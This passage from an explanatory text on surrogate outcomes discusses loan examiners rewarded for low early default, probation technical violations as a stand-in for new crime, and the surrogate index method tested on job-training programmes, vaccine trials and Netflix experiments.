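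The model also predicts that examiners will rank applicants by their risk of early default, not by profit. To test this, Dobbie and colleagues sorted examiners by leniency and compared the most lenient fifth with the next fifth, whose rejection rate was 8.5 percentage points higher. The stricter group had an early default rate 2.3 points lower, but the company earned £29 less per applicant from its decisions. Rejecting the same number of extra applicants at random would have cost the company less.

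Dobbie and colleagues say the examiners were nearly as good as a machine-learning algorithm at avoiding default. This is generous, since the algorithm would have cut defaults by 4.8 points with the same number of refusals, but the examiners did do much better than the credit score, which would have cut defaults by only 0.5 points. They clearly had some skill in predicting early default, but they had no skill in choosing refusals that would increase profit. Longer-serving examiners were slightly better than newer ones at avoiding default and worse at selecting for profit, as one would expect if they were learning to earn the bonus.

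The last prediction is that immigrants and older people should default more often in the short run than other applicants who are equally profitable in the long run. They did, and there was no such difference between men and women. But the effect was small. Among applicants with the same predicted risk of early default, predicted profits were £38 higher for immigrants and £24 higher for older people, about a fifteenth of the gaps among borderline applicants. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the smaller ones are averages over all applicants and predicted profits tend to vary less than actual profits. Even so, the bonus may not be the only cause of the gaps.

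The obvious alternative explanation, prejudice, fits poorly with how the company worked, because immigrants usually saw an examiner of their own background and the examiners tended to be older themselves. But people can be prejudiced against their own group, and the matching made it impossible to compare how examiners from different backgrounds treated the same immigrants.

Examiners might also have underestimated these applicants because of inaccurate stereotypes, but two findings count against this. One prominent theory holds that stereotypes exaggerate real differences between groups, so people should stereotype immigrants as unprofitable only if immigrants are overrepresented among the least profitable customers. Immigrants were instead 2.1 times as likely as people born in Britain to be in the top quarter for predicted profit, and older applicants were 2.6 times as likely as younger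 ones. Experience should also correct mistaken beliefs, yet experienced examiners were no less biased. This second finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because examiners had little reason to follow their customers long enough to learn how profitable they were.

A third possibility is that lending to immigrants and older people is riskier in ways the average profit doesn't reflect. Dobbie and colleagues recalculated the profits as if these loans were more than seven times as risky as the others, and the gaps remained.

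The bonus is the most likely main cause, at least for immigrants. The company did not run the most direct test, which would be to change the bonus for some examiners and not for others. Experiments elsewhere support the general idea. Dobbie and colleagues cite one in which commercial bank loan officers made better lending decisions when their incentives matched the bank's interests. They also cite an Indian study of small business loans, which found that making borrowers start repaying early reduces short-run default but also reduces long-run profits.

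Whatever the cause of the bias, the comparison between stricter and more lenient examiners is a case of the surrogate paradox. Customers who repaid their first loan tended to be more profitable, and stricter review reduced early defaults, but it also reduced profits. Strictness affected profits separately from its effect on early defaults, since the company earns nothing from applicants it turns away.

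More profitable lending is not necessarily better for the borrower. Dobbie and colleagues estimate that the company would earn 21% more per applicant if an algorithm trained on long-run profit made the decisions. Part of that gain would come from customers who repeatedly borrow at very high interest rates. Nobody knows whether the refused immigrants would have been better off with the loans.

### How much selection on a surrogate can gain

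How much a lender gains by selecting on an early outcome depends on r, its correlation with the final one. Suppose we measure both outcomes in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread around an average. If the relationship is a straight line, people who are k standard deviations above average on the surrogate will be, on average, only r × k above average on the final outcome:

gain in final outcome = r × gain in surrogate

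In the British data, repayment of the first loan explained about 25% of the variation in long-run profit. With a single predictor, that share is the square of the correlation, so the correlation was about 0.5.

A lender might score borrowers on their first few months of payments and offer further credit to the best fifth. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best fifth average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation r between score and long-run profit is 0.5, their long-run profit averages only 0.70 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of £400 in profit (an invented figure), each chosen customer brings in £280 more than average. If the lender could choose the most profitable fifth directly, each would bring in £560 more than average.

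The lender keeps half of the possible gain only as long as borrowers don't know about the rule. Once they do, some will borrow elsewhere to make their first payments on time. Their scores rise, but they are no more likely to repay in the long run. Suppose this behaviour doubles the variance of the scores and is unrelated to how profitable a borrower is. The correlation then falls to 0.5/√2, or 0.35, and the gain falls to £198.

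The extra debt may also make later default more likely. Suppose the lender's long-run profit falls by 0.6 standard deviations, or £240, for every standard deviation by which borrowers raise their scores this way. The correlation then becomes slightly negative.

| How the lender chooses its best fifth | Correlation with long-run profit | Profit per chosen customer, compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
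| By long-run profit, if it were known | 1 | +£560 |
| By early payments, before borrowers react | 0.5 | +£280 |
| By early payments, after some borrow elsewhere to pay on time | 0.35 | +£198 |
| The same, if the additional debt also reduces profit | −0.06 | −£40 |

In the last row, the customers with the best early records are worth less than the average customer. The lender would do better to choose customers at random, even though early payments were a fairly good predictor before the lender began to reward them.

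Reviewers can change a surrogate in similar ways. A loan officer who can set the payment schedule could delay the first large payment until after the bonus period, much as a later tax bill reduced first-year defaults in the American mortgages. The British company's examiners could not do this because they could only approve or refuse loans. They could reduce early defaults only by refusing more people or different people, but this still reduced profits.

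The company could have used the number of top-ups or the number of loans as its surrogate instead. These explained 34% and 41% of the variation in profit (correlations of about 0.58 and 0.64). But both take longer to observe than early default, and most examiners leave within six months. A bonus for top-ups would also encourage examiners to look for people likely to become dependent on expensive credit.

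All of these correlations are measured across individual borrowers. A company deciding which examiners to promote needs the correlation across examiners, which can be quite different. At the British lender, stricter examiners had fewer early defaults but also lower profits, so promoting those with the fewest early defaults would probably have reduced profits, even though borrowers who repaid their first loan were usually more profitable.

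## Technical violations as a stand-in for new crime

The British loan examiners could lower early defaults only by choosing different borrowers. Probation and parole officers have more influence over technical violations, the usual surrogate for new crime, because they carry out the checks that uncover violations and write the reports that record them.

Probation is a sentence served at home under supervision instead of in prison, and parole is supervised release after prison. A technical violation breaks the rules of probation or parole but is not a new crime. States spent more than $3 billion in 2023 jailing people for technical violations, according to the R Street Institute's *Boulders on the Hill*.

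### What officers record

*Who Gets a Second Chance?* (Rose, 2021) describes probation in North Carolina, where probationers must pay court costs and a supervision fee of $30 to $50 a month, report regularly to an officer, take drug tests, get permission to travel and try to keep a job. Half of the probation terms that began between 2006 and 2010 included a violation for unpaid fees, 29% included one for failing to report, and 18% included a failed drug test. Officers cited people twice as often for moving house or changing jobs without notice as for a new felony.

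An officer who finds a deliberate violation files a report, and the probationer goes before a judge. The judge can give a warning, change the conditions or revoke probation, which means sending the person to jail or prison to serve the suspended sentence. Judges revoked probation in 45% of hearings, and in 85% of those where the officer recommended it. Rose spent several days with officers in Durham and found that most saw their job as making sure people followed their conditions rather than identifying the most dangerous ones.

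Violations are attractive as a surrogate because they are quick to observe. An officer can record a missed appointment the same day, whereas a conviction requires a crime, an arrest and a court case.

Some risk assessments count past technical violations as a risk factor. One is the Service Planning Instrument, which officers in the Canadian province of Alberta use to score people under supervision. In *Using Strength and Risk Factors to Inform Treatment Typologies Over Time*, Wanamaker and Brown (2021) studied 6,675 men assessed with this instrument and counted only new charges, not technical violations, as reoffending.

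Other evaluations use violations, or the revocations that follow, as a measure of failure. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *To Safely Cut Incarceration, States Rethink Responses to Supervision Violations* (2019) compared revocation rates before and after a 2011 law that required North Carolina's officers to match supervision to each person's risk. Revocations fell by half, and Pew reports better outcomes at every level of risk. But the same law stopped courts from revoking probation for most technical violations, so the rate would have fallen even if nobody had behaved differently.

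### North Carolina's 2011 reform

When a court imprisons someone for breaking a probation rule, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if left on probation. This is the selective labels problem again, and Rose used the 2011 law to get around it. For violations from 1 December 2011, courts could revoke probation only for a new crime or for absconding (fleeing supervision). For unpaid fees, failed drug tests and missed appointments, they could order at most 90 days of confinement.

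Rose combined the state's probation records with court records that cover nearly all arrests. The main analysis uses 546,006 probation terms that began one to three years before the reform or up to two years after it. The control group was people on unsupervised probation. They have no probation officer, and courts almost never imprisoned them for breaking rules, so the reform barely affected them. They had committed less serious offences than supervised probationers, but the two groups' arrest rates had moved in parallel for over three years before the reform.

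Before the reform, 14.9% of supervised probationers lost their probation for technical violations within a year, and police arrested 28.7% for a new offence. Compared with the control group, revocations fell by 5.32 percentage points after the reform and arrests rose by 1.96 points. If arrests rose only because more people were free to commit crimes, all the additional arrests were among the people whom the reform had spared:

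share of spared probationers whom police arrested = 1.96 / 5.32 = 37%

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 46%, and Rose's summary rounds the figure to 40%. The calculation would be wrong if lighter punishment had encouraged crime. Rose checked this by counting only arrests before a person's first violation, which revocation could not have prevented, and found no increase. People also didn't break more rules after the reform.

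The table shows the results as errors per 1,000 probationers in their first year. It leaves out the roughly one in ten who would lose their probation for a technical violation even under the new rules.

| Per 1,000 probationers | All | Black | Non-Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police would arrest them if they stayed free | 339 | 376 | 313 |
| Of these, revoked first under the old rules | 22 | 26 | 22 |
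| Of these, not revoked (missed reoffenders) | 317 | 350 | 291 |
| Police would not arrest them | 661 | 624 | 687 |
| Of these, revoked anyway (false positives) | 37 | 57 | 17 |
| Share of revocations that were correct warnings | 37% | 31% | 56% |

The old rules missed about 94% of the people whom police would arrest within the year, and most of the people they caught were false positives. Rose considers revocation meaningfully better than chance, because the 37% arrest rate among those revoked is well above the 29% whom police arrested before the reform. That comparison favors revocation, since people in prison could not add to the 29%. The table's arrest rate for everyone is 34%, only slightly below the 37%. On the other hand, courts revoked people partway through the year, so police had less than a full year to arrest those whom the reform spared. Some of the false positives may also have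 committed crimes later.

Revocation helped identify which non-Black probationers, most of whom were white, would otherwise have been arrested, but among Black probationers it was no better than picking people at random. Courts revoked the probation of 9.1% of Black probationers whom police would not have arrested and 6.8% of those whom they would have. Before the reform, the revocation rate was 17.6% for Black probationers and 12.7% for others. The reform closed this gap, yet arrests rose by similar amounts in both groups (2.3 and 2.0 percentage points).

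Rose found little sign that individual officers caused the difference. For the same violation, officers recommended revocation equally often for Black and non-Black probationers, and Black officers cited Black probationers for administrative violations as often as they cited others. Officers of all backgrounds may still have been harsher on Black probationers when deciding what to record. According to Rose's *Online Appendix for “Who Gets a Second Chance?”*, among people convicted of felonies whom the reform spared, Black probationers were less likely to be confined at all, so short confinement doesn't explain the difference in arrests. If police watch Black probationers more closely, arrests overstate their share of crime, and the true difference in accuracy is larger.

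The reform changed several rules at once, so Rose used a statistical model to separate their effects. Unpaid fees were the worst predictor. Among Black men, those who could not pay were less likely to reoffend than those who could. Enforcing the drug rules instead of the fee rules would catch 2 to 3 percentage points more of the Black men who would reoffend and imprison 12 points fewer of those who would not. Unpaid fees predict poorly partly because they build up late in a probation term, when police have already arrested many of the riskiest people. This supposedly early measure therefore often comes after the outcome it is meant to predict.

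### Closer supervision in the RAND experiment

Supervision also affects how many violations there are to find. The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment that the research organisation RAND evaluated for the US Justice Department between 1986 and 1991. *Evaluating Intensive Supervision Probation/Parole* (Petersilia and Turner, 1993) covers about 2,000 adults at 14 sites in nine states. Most were men with long criminal records, though none had a current conviction for a violent crime.

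Each site designed its own programme of intensive supervision, with frequent contact, unannounced drug tests and strict enforcement of the rules. The sites decided who was eligible, and the researchers then randomly assigned those people to the programme or a control group and followed them for a year. At two sites, where the programme was an alternative to prison, the experiment largely failed because one had too few participants and judges and officers at the other overrode the random assignment. The clearest comparison comes from the eight sites where the control group got routine supervision.

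| Site | Monthly meetings with an officer: intensive / routine | People with a technical violation: intensive / routine | People arrested: intensive / routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contra Costa, California | 2.7 / 0.5 | 64% / 41% | 29% / 27% |
| Los Angeles, California | 4.1 / 0.6 | 61% / 57% | 32% / 30% |
| Seattle, Washington | 3.4 / 0.8 | 73% / 48% | 46% / 36% |
| Santa Fe, New Mexico | 10.6 / 2.8 | 69% / 62% | 48% / 28% |
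| Des Moines, Iowa | 5.8 / 3.8 | 59% / 55% | 24% / 29% |
| Winchester, Virginia | 8.1 / 1.9 | 64% / 36% | 25% / 12% |
| Dallas, Texas | 3.3 / 1.5 | 20% / 13% | 39% / 30% |
| Houston, Texas | 4.0 / 1.9 | 81% / 33% | 44% / 40% |

Technical violations were more common under intensive supervision at all eight sites, and the difference was statistically significant in Contra Costa, Seattle, Winchester and Houston. None of the differences in arrests was significant. On average, 65% of people under intensive supervision had a technical violation, compared with 38% under routine supervision. The average arrest rates were 37% and 33%, respectively. The averages for intensive supervision include all 14 sites. At the three sites in Georgia, where both groups met their officers about equally often, the difference in violations was not significant.

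Even the small difference in arrests may not reflect more crime. Petersilia and Turner point out that closer surveillance makes police more likely to detect a crime, so someone under intensive supervision could commit fewer crimes and still have more arrests. They found no difference between the groups in convictions for those arrests.

They also doubted that a person's violations predict that person's crimes. In California and Texas, they found few significant correlations between how many violations people had and how many times they were arrested. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because prison keeps some people with violations from committing the crimes that would have produced a correlation. Rose's method avoids this problem.

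In Houston the additional violations led to more returns to prison, with 21% of the intensive group sent back for technical violations over the year, compared with 4% of the routine group. CrimeSolutions, the Justice Department's catalogue of programme evaluations, treats Houston's higher violation rate as a negative effect of the programme. That is correct if the aim was to reduce violations, but the rate is not evidence that participants committed more crime.

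### Shorter supervision in Illinois

If supervision produces violations, shorter supervision should lead to fewer of them even when crime stays the same. *The Impacts of Parole Supervision* (Brinkman, Jordan and Neal, 2026) tested this in Illinois. In December 2022, the state cut supervision after prison from twelve months to six for people convicted of the two least serious classes of felony. It left the term at twelve months for the next two classes, which served as the control group. The sample was 4,366 people who left prison between June 2022 and June 2023.

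| Return to prison within a year | Term cut to six months: before / after | Term still twelve months: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| For a technical violation | 14.8% / 8.4% | 14.1% / 17.2% |
| For a new crime | 7.4% / 6.8% | 6.5% / 5.2% |

After adjusting for differences between the groups, Brinkman and colleagues estimate that the reform lowered the share of people who returned to prison within a year by about 10 percentage points. Nearly all of the drop came from fewer returns for technical violations. Returns for new crimes did not change significantly over any period from two to fifteen months.

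Prison records miss people whom courts convict but don't imprison, so Brinkman and colleagues also matched 1,784 people to court records in Cook County, which includes Chicago. After fifteen months, the estimated effect on felony convictions and returns to prison for new crimes, counted together, was a fall of 1.8 points, which could easily be chance. The sample is too small to rule out a modest rise in crime. The latest revision of *The Impacts of Parole Supervision* is suitably careful, reporting no "measurable harms to public safety".

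North Carolina's reform did increase arrests, but probationers there stayed under supervision while courts lost the power to imprison them for most violations. In Illinois, supervision ended sooner. Brinkman and colleagues suggest that this could offset the crimes committed by people who would otherwise have been in prison, because supervision may lead police to detect more crimes or make it harder for people to rebuild a lawful life.

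A statistical model was used to predict what would happen to the same people under different terms of supervision. With three months of supervision, 2.5% would return to prison for technical violations within fifteen months, compared with 15.4% with twelve months. Returns for new crimes would differ much less, at 7.5% and 8.5%. An evaluator who used technical violations as the surrogate would conclude that people on the longer term were about six times as likely to fail.

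The Cook County records also show that "technical" is not always an accurate label. When police arrest someone on parole, the prison department may record the return to prison as technical long before a court decides the new case. Brinkman and colleagues reclassified the returns that they could link to a new sentence. Even so, of the 271 people still in the technical category, 214 (79%) had a new court case within fifteen months of release, compared with 18% of those who never went back. Technical returns therefore appear to predict individual crime very well, partly because many of them already involve an alleged crime. Yet the reform cut technical returns sharply without a detectable change in convictions, so its effect on them was a poor guide to its effect on crime. Rose avoided the overlap between technical returns and alleged crimes by counting a revocation as technical only if no arrest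 came before it.

In Louisiana, the surrogate and the final outcome moved in opposite directions after a 2007 law limited confinement for technical violations to 90 days for people whose original offences were nonviolent. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported that the share who returned to custody for a new crime within a year of release fell from 7.9% to 6.2%, while the share who returned for a technical violation rose from 21.4% to 24.4%. Returns for technical violations probably rose because people spent more of the year under supervision and so had more time to break its rules. Other changes between the two periods may have contributed, but an evaluator with data only on technical violations would have concluded that the law had made things worse.

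### How a risk score can confirm itself

Many agencies use risk scores to decide how closely to supervise people. In Pennsylvania, parolees whose scores fall just above a cut-off get closer supervision than those just below it, although their risk is almost the same. The economist Michael LaForest (who also publishes as LaForest-Tucker) measured the effect of supervision using these cut-offs and differences between the staff who set parole conditions. Overall, more supervision led to more violations but had little effect on new arrests.

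A high score brings closer supervision, which uncovers more violations, and those violations make the score look accurate. If the next assessment counts past violations, as the one in Alberta does, they also help keep the score high.

A score with no predictive value at all can benefit from this. Suppose 2,000 people have the same risk of committing a crime, and a computer labels half of them high-risk at random. Officers check the high-risk group every week and the others every month, and each check has a 2% chance of uncovering a violation. The chance of at least one violation in a year is then

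high-risk group: 1 − 0.98⁵² = 65%

others: 1 − 0.98¹² = 22%

The high-risk group appears to be three times as likely to fail, though the only difference is the number of checks.

The same thing happens when an officer overrides the score. Moving someone from low to high risk raises that person's chance of a recorded violation from 22% to 65%, so about two thirds of these overrides will look right. Someone moved from high to low risk has a 78% chance of finishing the year without a violation, so most of those overrides will look right too. The officer seems to have improved on the algorithm in both directions without knowing anything about who is dangerous.

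Close supervision both uncovers technical violations and creates them, because each additional appointment is another one to miss. Biopsy results don't have this flaw, because a radiologist's decision to recall a woman affects whether doctors find her cancer but doesn't cause the cancer.

The number of recorded violations depends heavily on the officer, even when the level of supervision stays the same. In *Parole Officer Effects on Reentry*, LaForest-Tucker (2023) studied parolees in Pennsylvania who were assigned to officers almost at random. Officers affected how many violations their parolees had on record, but not how many later arrests. Parolees had fewer violations when their officers prioritized personal support. If an agency rewarded officers for low violation counts, they could earn the reward by recording fewer violations, a simpler option than the British loan examiners had.

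Comparing violations per check would remove the difference in the example, since the rate is 2% in both groups. But officers may check most carefully when they already suspect something, so the rates would still not be fully comparable. A better test of an override is to compare people under the same level of supervision, or to assign the level at random and count new crimes.

### The case for treating violations as warnings

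Doleac and LaForest (2022) explain that supervision is meant to deter crime by making people expect punishment, and to keep them out of risky situations, for instance by requiring them to stay home at night and avoid alcohol. On this view, more violations under closer supervision can mean that supervision is working, because officers are intervening before a crime occurs.

Some evidence supports using technical violations as a stand-in for new crime. Arrests in North Carolina rose when courts stopped imprisoning probationers for breaking the rules, so the old policy had been preventing some arrests. More than half of the non-Black probationers imprisoned under that policy would otherwise have been arrested within the year. Brinkman and colleagues also cite a study by Banan and Macdonald of another part of North Carolina's 2011 reform, which introduced nine months of supervision for people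 leaving prison after less serious offences. Fewer of them returned to prison with new convictions, although about a quarter returned for breaking the rules. Some of the apparent reduction in crime may have occurred because people already back in prison had less opportunity to offend.

The RAND experiment had one success, in Ventura, California, where police arrested 32% of the intensive group and 53% of the control group. The difference was significant, but it may be chance because the experiment covered many sites. Technical violation rates would not have shown this difference, since 70% of the intensive group and 73% of the control group had a violation.

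The evidence for deterrence is weaker. If the threat of prison had been deterring violations among North Carolina's probationers, violations should have increased when the threat largely disappeared, and they did not. Rose suggests that the remaining threat of short confinement may have had some effect. Brinkman and colleagues describe an experiment in Philadelphia in which probationers had at least twice the usual contact with officers, and their offending after a year was no different from the control group's.

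The remaining benefit of revocation is that people cannot commit crimes while in prison, but preventing crime this way is expensive. North Carolina revoked the probation of about 2.7 people for each one whom police would otherwise have arrested within a year. For people convicted of felonies, revocation led to an average of 221 days in prison. Rose calculates that for every $100 the state spent on these revocations, it saved $35 on imprisoning people for new crimes. To justify the remaining expense, preventing an arrest would have to be worth about $43,000 to society, and the most common new offence was a minor misdemeanour. The required value was about $48,000 for Black probationers and $21,000 for others. Rose's estimates of what the crimes cost are too imprecise to show whether the policy was worthwhile, and the calculation leaves out prisoners' lost earnings and the hardship of prison.

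Responding to a violation also doesn't have to mean prison. A failed drug test can be a good reason to offer treatment, even if most people who fail one would not go on to commit a crime. The case for using violations as warnings is strongest for failed drug tests and missed appointments, which predicted new arrests better than other violations did. It is weakest for unpaid fees, the violation that North Carolina's officers recorded most often.

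## Combining several early outcomes into one prediction

North Carolina's probation officers recorded many kinds of violations, and some predicted future arrests better than others. An evaluator who counts violations gives an unpaid fee the same weight as a failed drug test. The surrogate index of Athey and colleagues instead weights each early outcome by how well it predicted the final outcome in the past.

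### How the index works

The method needs two sets of data. The old data contain both the early and the final outcomes. The new data come from an experiment that is too recent to have final outcomes. The evaluator then takes three steps:

1. Use the old data to build a model that predicts the final outcome from the early outcomes and people's background characteristics.
2. Apply the model to everyone in the new experiment.
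3. Compare the average prediction in the intervention group with the average in the control group.

Write S for the early outcomes, X for the background characteristics, Y for the final outcome and E for an average. The surrogate index is

index(S, X) = E(Y | S, X), calculated in the old data

and the estimated effect is

average index in the intervention group − average index in the control group

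Suppose a lender's algorithm sets borrowers' credit limits, and the lender wants to know whether having loan officers review the limits would reduce defaults over five years. It picks half of its new borrowers at random for review. In its old records, 5% of borrowers with no early trouble defaulted. Missing a payment in the first six months added 30 percentage points to the risk, and using the full credit limit added 10.

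| First six months | Algorithm alone | Algorithm and officer |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment | 12% | 9% |
| Used up the credit limit | 30% | 24% |
| Predicted five-year default rate | 5 + 3.6 + 3.0 = 11.6% | 5 + 2.7 + 2.4 = 10.1% |

The index predicts that review prevents 1.5 defaults per 100 borrowers, and the lender gets this estimate four and a half years early. Day and Duffy predict deaths in the same way, using types of tumour as the early outcome, but Athey and colleagues also allow for uncertainty in the weights.

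### What has to be true

Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but the method needs two further assumptions. The first, surrogacy, is Prentice's criterion applied to all the early outcomes together, so the whole effect must pass through them.

Using several early outcomes makes it more plausible that they capture a decision's full effect on the long-term outcome. Athey and colleagues give the example of a misleading advertisement that many people click on but few find useful. If clicks usually lead to purchases, an index that uses only clicks will predict too many sales. Adding the time people spend on the website helps, because people who clicked by mistake soon leave.

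Surrogacy can also fail when a treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the early outcomes. The World Bank's *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts* describes a wage subsidy for young women in Jordan. Some women would work with or without it, some would never work, and some work only while the subsidy lasts. The subsidy raises early employment only in this last group, so the gain disappears when the subsidy ends. The index would still predict a lasting gain, because in ordinary records women who have jobs at 23 usually still have them at 30.

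In this example, women's underlying attachment to work affects both their early and later employment. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), hidden common causes like this make an index overstate effects and can even lead to the surrogate paradox.

The second assumption, comparability, is that the early outcomes predict the final one in the same way in the old and new data. In the lender's case, a missed payment must still add 30 points to the risk of default. Researchers who used surrogates had relied on this assumption for decades but, according to Athey and colleagues, had rarely stated it.

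### The California job-training test

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a programme that helped Californian welfare recipients find work. In the late 1980s, a trial in Riverside randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points and earnings by $249 a quarter.

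Athey and colleagues set these long-term results aside and tried to estimate them from the early ones. They built the index from the records of 13,725 people at three other California sites, using employment, earnings and welfare payments as the early outcomes. The table shows how the Riverside estimates changed as the team added more quarters of data.

| Quarters of early data | Average employment effect so far | Nine-year employment effect, from the index | Nine-year effect on quarterly earnings, from the index |
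|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points | $42 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 | $131 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | $155 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 | $173 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | $239 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | $249 |
| 36 | 6.4 | 5.8 | $211 |
| True nine-year effect | | 6.4 | $249 |

The programme's effect on employment was large at first and then faded. Anyone who assumed after six quarters that it would last would have overestimated the nine-year effect by more than 80%. The index came within 0.3 points, seven and a half years before the final data were complete. With only one quarter of data, however, it found about a sixth of the true effect. (Small gaps mean little here. With all 36 quarters the index should match the true effect exactly, yet it gives 5.8 points.)

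The six-quarter estimate was also more precise than the direct nine-year one, with a standard error 35% smaller. The direct estimate would have needed a trial with about 2.4 times as many people to be as precise. As with Day and Duffy's predicted deaths, the extra precision depends on surrogacy. The index leaves out later changes in employment that the early outcomes don't predict, and surrogacy holds only if the programme doesn't affect those changes.

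Since the final outcomes were available, Athey and colleagues could check both assumptions. For surrogacy, they compared participants and controls in Riverside who had the same background and early outcomes. With one quarter of early data, participants' long-term employment was still 5.2 points higher, but with six quarters the difference was 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. *Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* (2026) reanalysed the GAIN data and likewise found that errors shrank as the number of quarters rose from two to twelve.

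The comparability assumption failed when tested. With six quarters of data, long-term employment in Riverside was 1.1 points lower than among similar people at the other sites, a statistically significant difference. The estimate was probably accurate anyway, because a shortfall that affects participants and controls equally cancels out when we compare them. A difference between sites in how much an early job raises long-term employment would distort the estimate.

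Athey and colleagues could tell that six quarters were enough because they already knew the long-term effect. An evaluator with a new programme would not know whether to stop at two quarters, six or twelve. The researchers therefore propose a public library of indexes that records, for each kind of intervention, the smallest set of early outcomes that reproduced known long-term effects.

### Limits on the bias

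Athey and colleagues also calculated how far the six-quarter estimate could be off if an assumption were false. The programme's effect on employment could be anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points without surrogacy, and from −7.6 to +19.4 points without comparability. Both ranges include substantial harm, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumptions.

An evaluator can narrow the range by assuming that any violation of surrogacy is small. Suppose that among people with the same background and early outcomes, the intervention changes the final outcome by at most c. The resulting bias is at most c times a factor between 0 and 1, which the evaluator can calculate from the experiment. The factor is close to 1 when the early outcomes are similar in both groups.

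If the lender is confident that review changes the default rate by at most 1 percentage point among borrowers with the same early record, it can conclude that review prevents between 0.5 and 2.5 defaults per 100 borrowers, and so that review helps. But the 1-point limit is hard to justify, because the early data can't confirm it.

### Underestimates in longer trials

*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) tested the index on nine randomised trials in developing countries. The trials covered programmes such as cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, and lasted 5 to 20 years. The true long-term effects averaged 0.105 standard deviations, and the index underestimated this average by about 0.05, or about half. The typical error in a single estimate was about 0.10 standard deviations, almost as large as the average effect. The index's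 standard errors were about half the size of those from the real long-term outcomes, so its estimates were often precise but wrong.

These results come from tests under favourable conditions. Bernard and colleagues built each index from the control group of the same trial, which made comparability very likely to hold. They also point out that researchers tend to follow up programmes whose early effects were promising and likely to last, which should make the long-term effects easier to predict.

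Combining many early outcomes reduced bias surprisingly little. The average bias was −0.049 with an ordinary regression on all of them and −0.059 with only the best single predictor. Indexes with a stronger individual-level association were no less biased.

Bernard and colleagues think the main problem is missing pathways. Deworming may raise adult income through schooling, which the trial measured, and through social skills, which it didn't. If both effects are positive, leaving one out makes the estimate too low. Another cause they give is that the predictions cluster around the average, but this is less convincing because predictions vary less than real outcomes even when an index is perfectly valid.

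They suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. That would be unsafe in a case like the Jordanian subsidy, where the index is higher than the true effect.

Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, found that the standard index also greatly underestimated the gains from Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. The index used employment and earnings in the second and third years to predict a fourth-year earnings gain of $7.05 a week, but the actual gain was $15.30. It also predicted a rise of 0.8 percentage points in the share of weeks worked, but the actual rise was 2.9.

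The likely reason is that the index treated two groups with low early earnings alike. Young people who earn little early on tend to earn little later too, but some participants earned little because they were in training, which raised their later pay. Participants earned $8.60 a week more in the fourth year than controls with the same early record, which violates surrogacy, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

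Hung and Chen corrected for hidden differences in ability by using data on whether each person had a high-school equivalency certificate and whether English was their first language. This raised the estimate to $16.43, close to the true value, but more than doubled the standard error. The correction also assumes that first language has no direct effect on later earnings, which is doubtful.

### Vaccine trials and a changing virus

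An index can also fail because conditions change. In *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*, Stijven and Gilbert (2025) studied COVID-19 vaccine trials, with symptomatic infection as the final outcome. They built indexes from people's antibody levels and characteristics such as age, then measured the trial-level association across six sets of trial data.

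The correlation between antibody levels and protection was about 0.57 when the antibodies were measured by their ability to neutralise an early reference strain. It rose to about 0.88 after the levels were adjusted for the strains circulating during each trial, since the same level meant less protection once the virus had changed. The uncertainty is large because there were only six sets of data, and the confidence interval for the higher figure runs from about 0.3 to 0.95.

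### Launch decisions at Netflix

Internet companies can test an index far more often, because they run thousands of experiments. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 randomised experiments at Netflix. These compared 1,098 variants of the company's personalisation algorithms with the existing versions. The researchers used the first 14 days of an outcome to predict its average over 63 days, and checked whether the predicted and actual averages led to the same conclusion.

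The index and the 63-day average agreed about 95% of the time. This overstates how well the index predicts, because most variants had no significant effect on either measure, which counts as agreement, and because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days. Of the variants Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% had a significant benefit after 63 days and none were significantly harmful. The index identified 65% of the variants that had a significant benefit after 63 days.

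Missing a third of the improvements may be acceptable at Netflix. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the company could make up for it by running 53% more experiments, and two-week tests would allow up to four times as many. A hospital or a court that tries one new review procedure every few years can't compensate by running more experiments.

Another company experiment, reported in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), shows why the weighting matters. After the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. But a targeting policy chosen to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the company's existing policy.

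*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought it rare for an effect to be good in the short run and bad in the long run, or the reverse, but they identified exceptions. In one, Facebook switched off filters against clickbait and other low-quality content for some users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years.

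The experts also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, an early measurement of the final outcome. An early measurement is little help when the final outcome is death or a rare crime, because there may be almost no early cases to count. The experts warned that companies usually stop clearly harmful experiments early, which leaves little long-term evidence on whether an index would detect harm.

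### Using the index to judge a reviewed algorithm

The method is easiest to apply when an organisation randomly chooses which of an algorithm's decisions a person will review, then records the same early outcomes for every decision, reviewed or not. The lender in the credit-limit example can do this because every borrower has a payment record. If its officers could reject applicants, those they rejected would have no payments to include in the index.

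The index also estimates an average effect and is a poor guide to individual overrides. Even in examples that Bernard and colleagues chose because they had low bias, the predictions accounted for only 2% to 33% of the variation in people's final outcomes. The lender might learn that review prevents defaults overall without learning whether an officer was right about a particular borrower.

Review can also change an early outcome directly. If officers raise some credit limits, fewer borrowers will reach their limits, and the index would improve even though larger debts don't make those borrowers safer. The lender should leave out any early outcome that the reviewer can change this way, or measure it differently, for instance by the amount borrowed instead of the share of the limit used.

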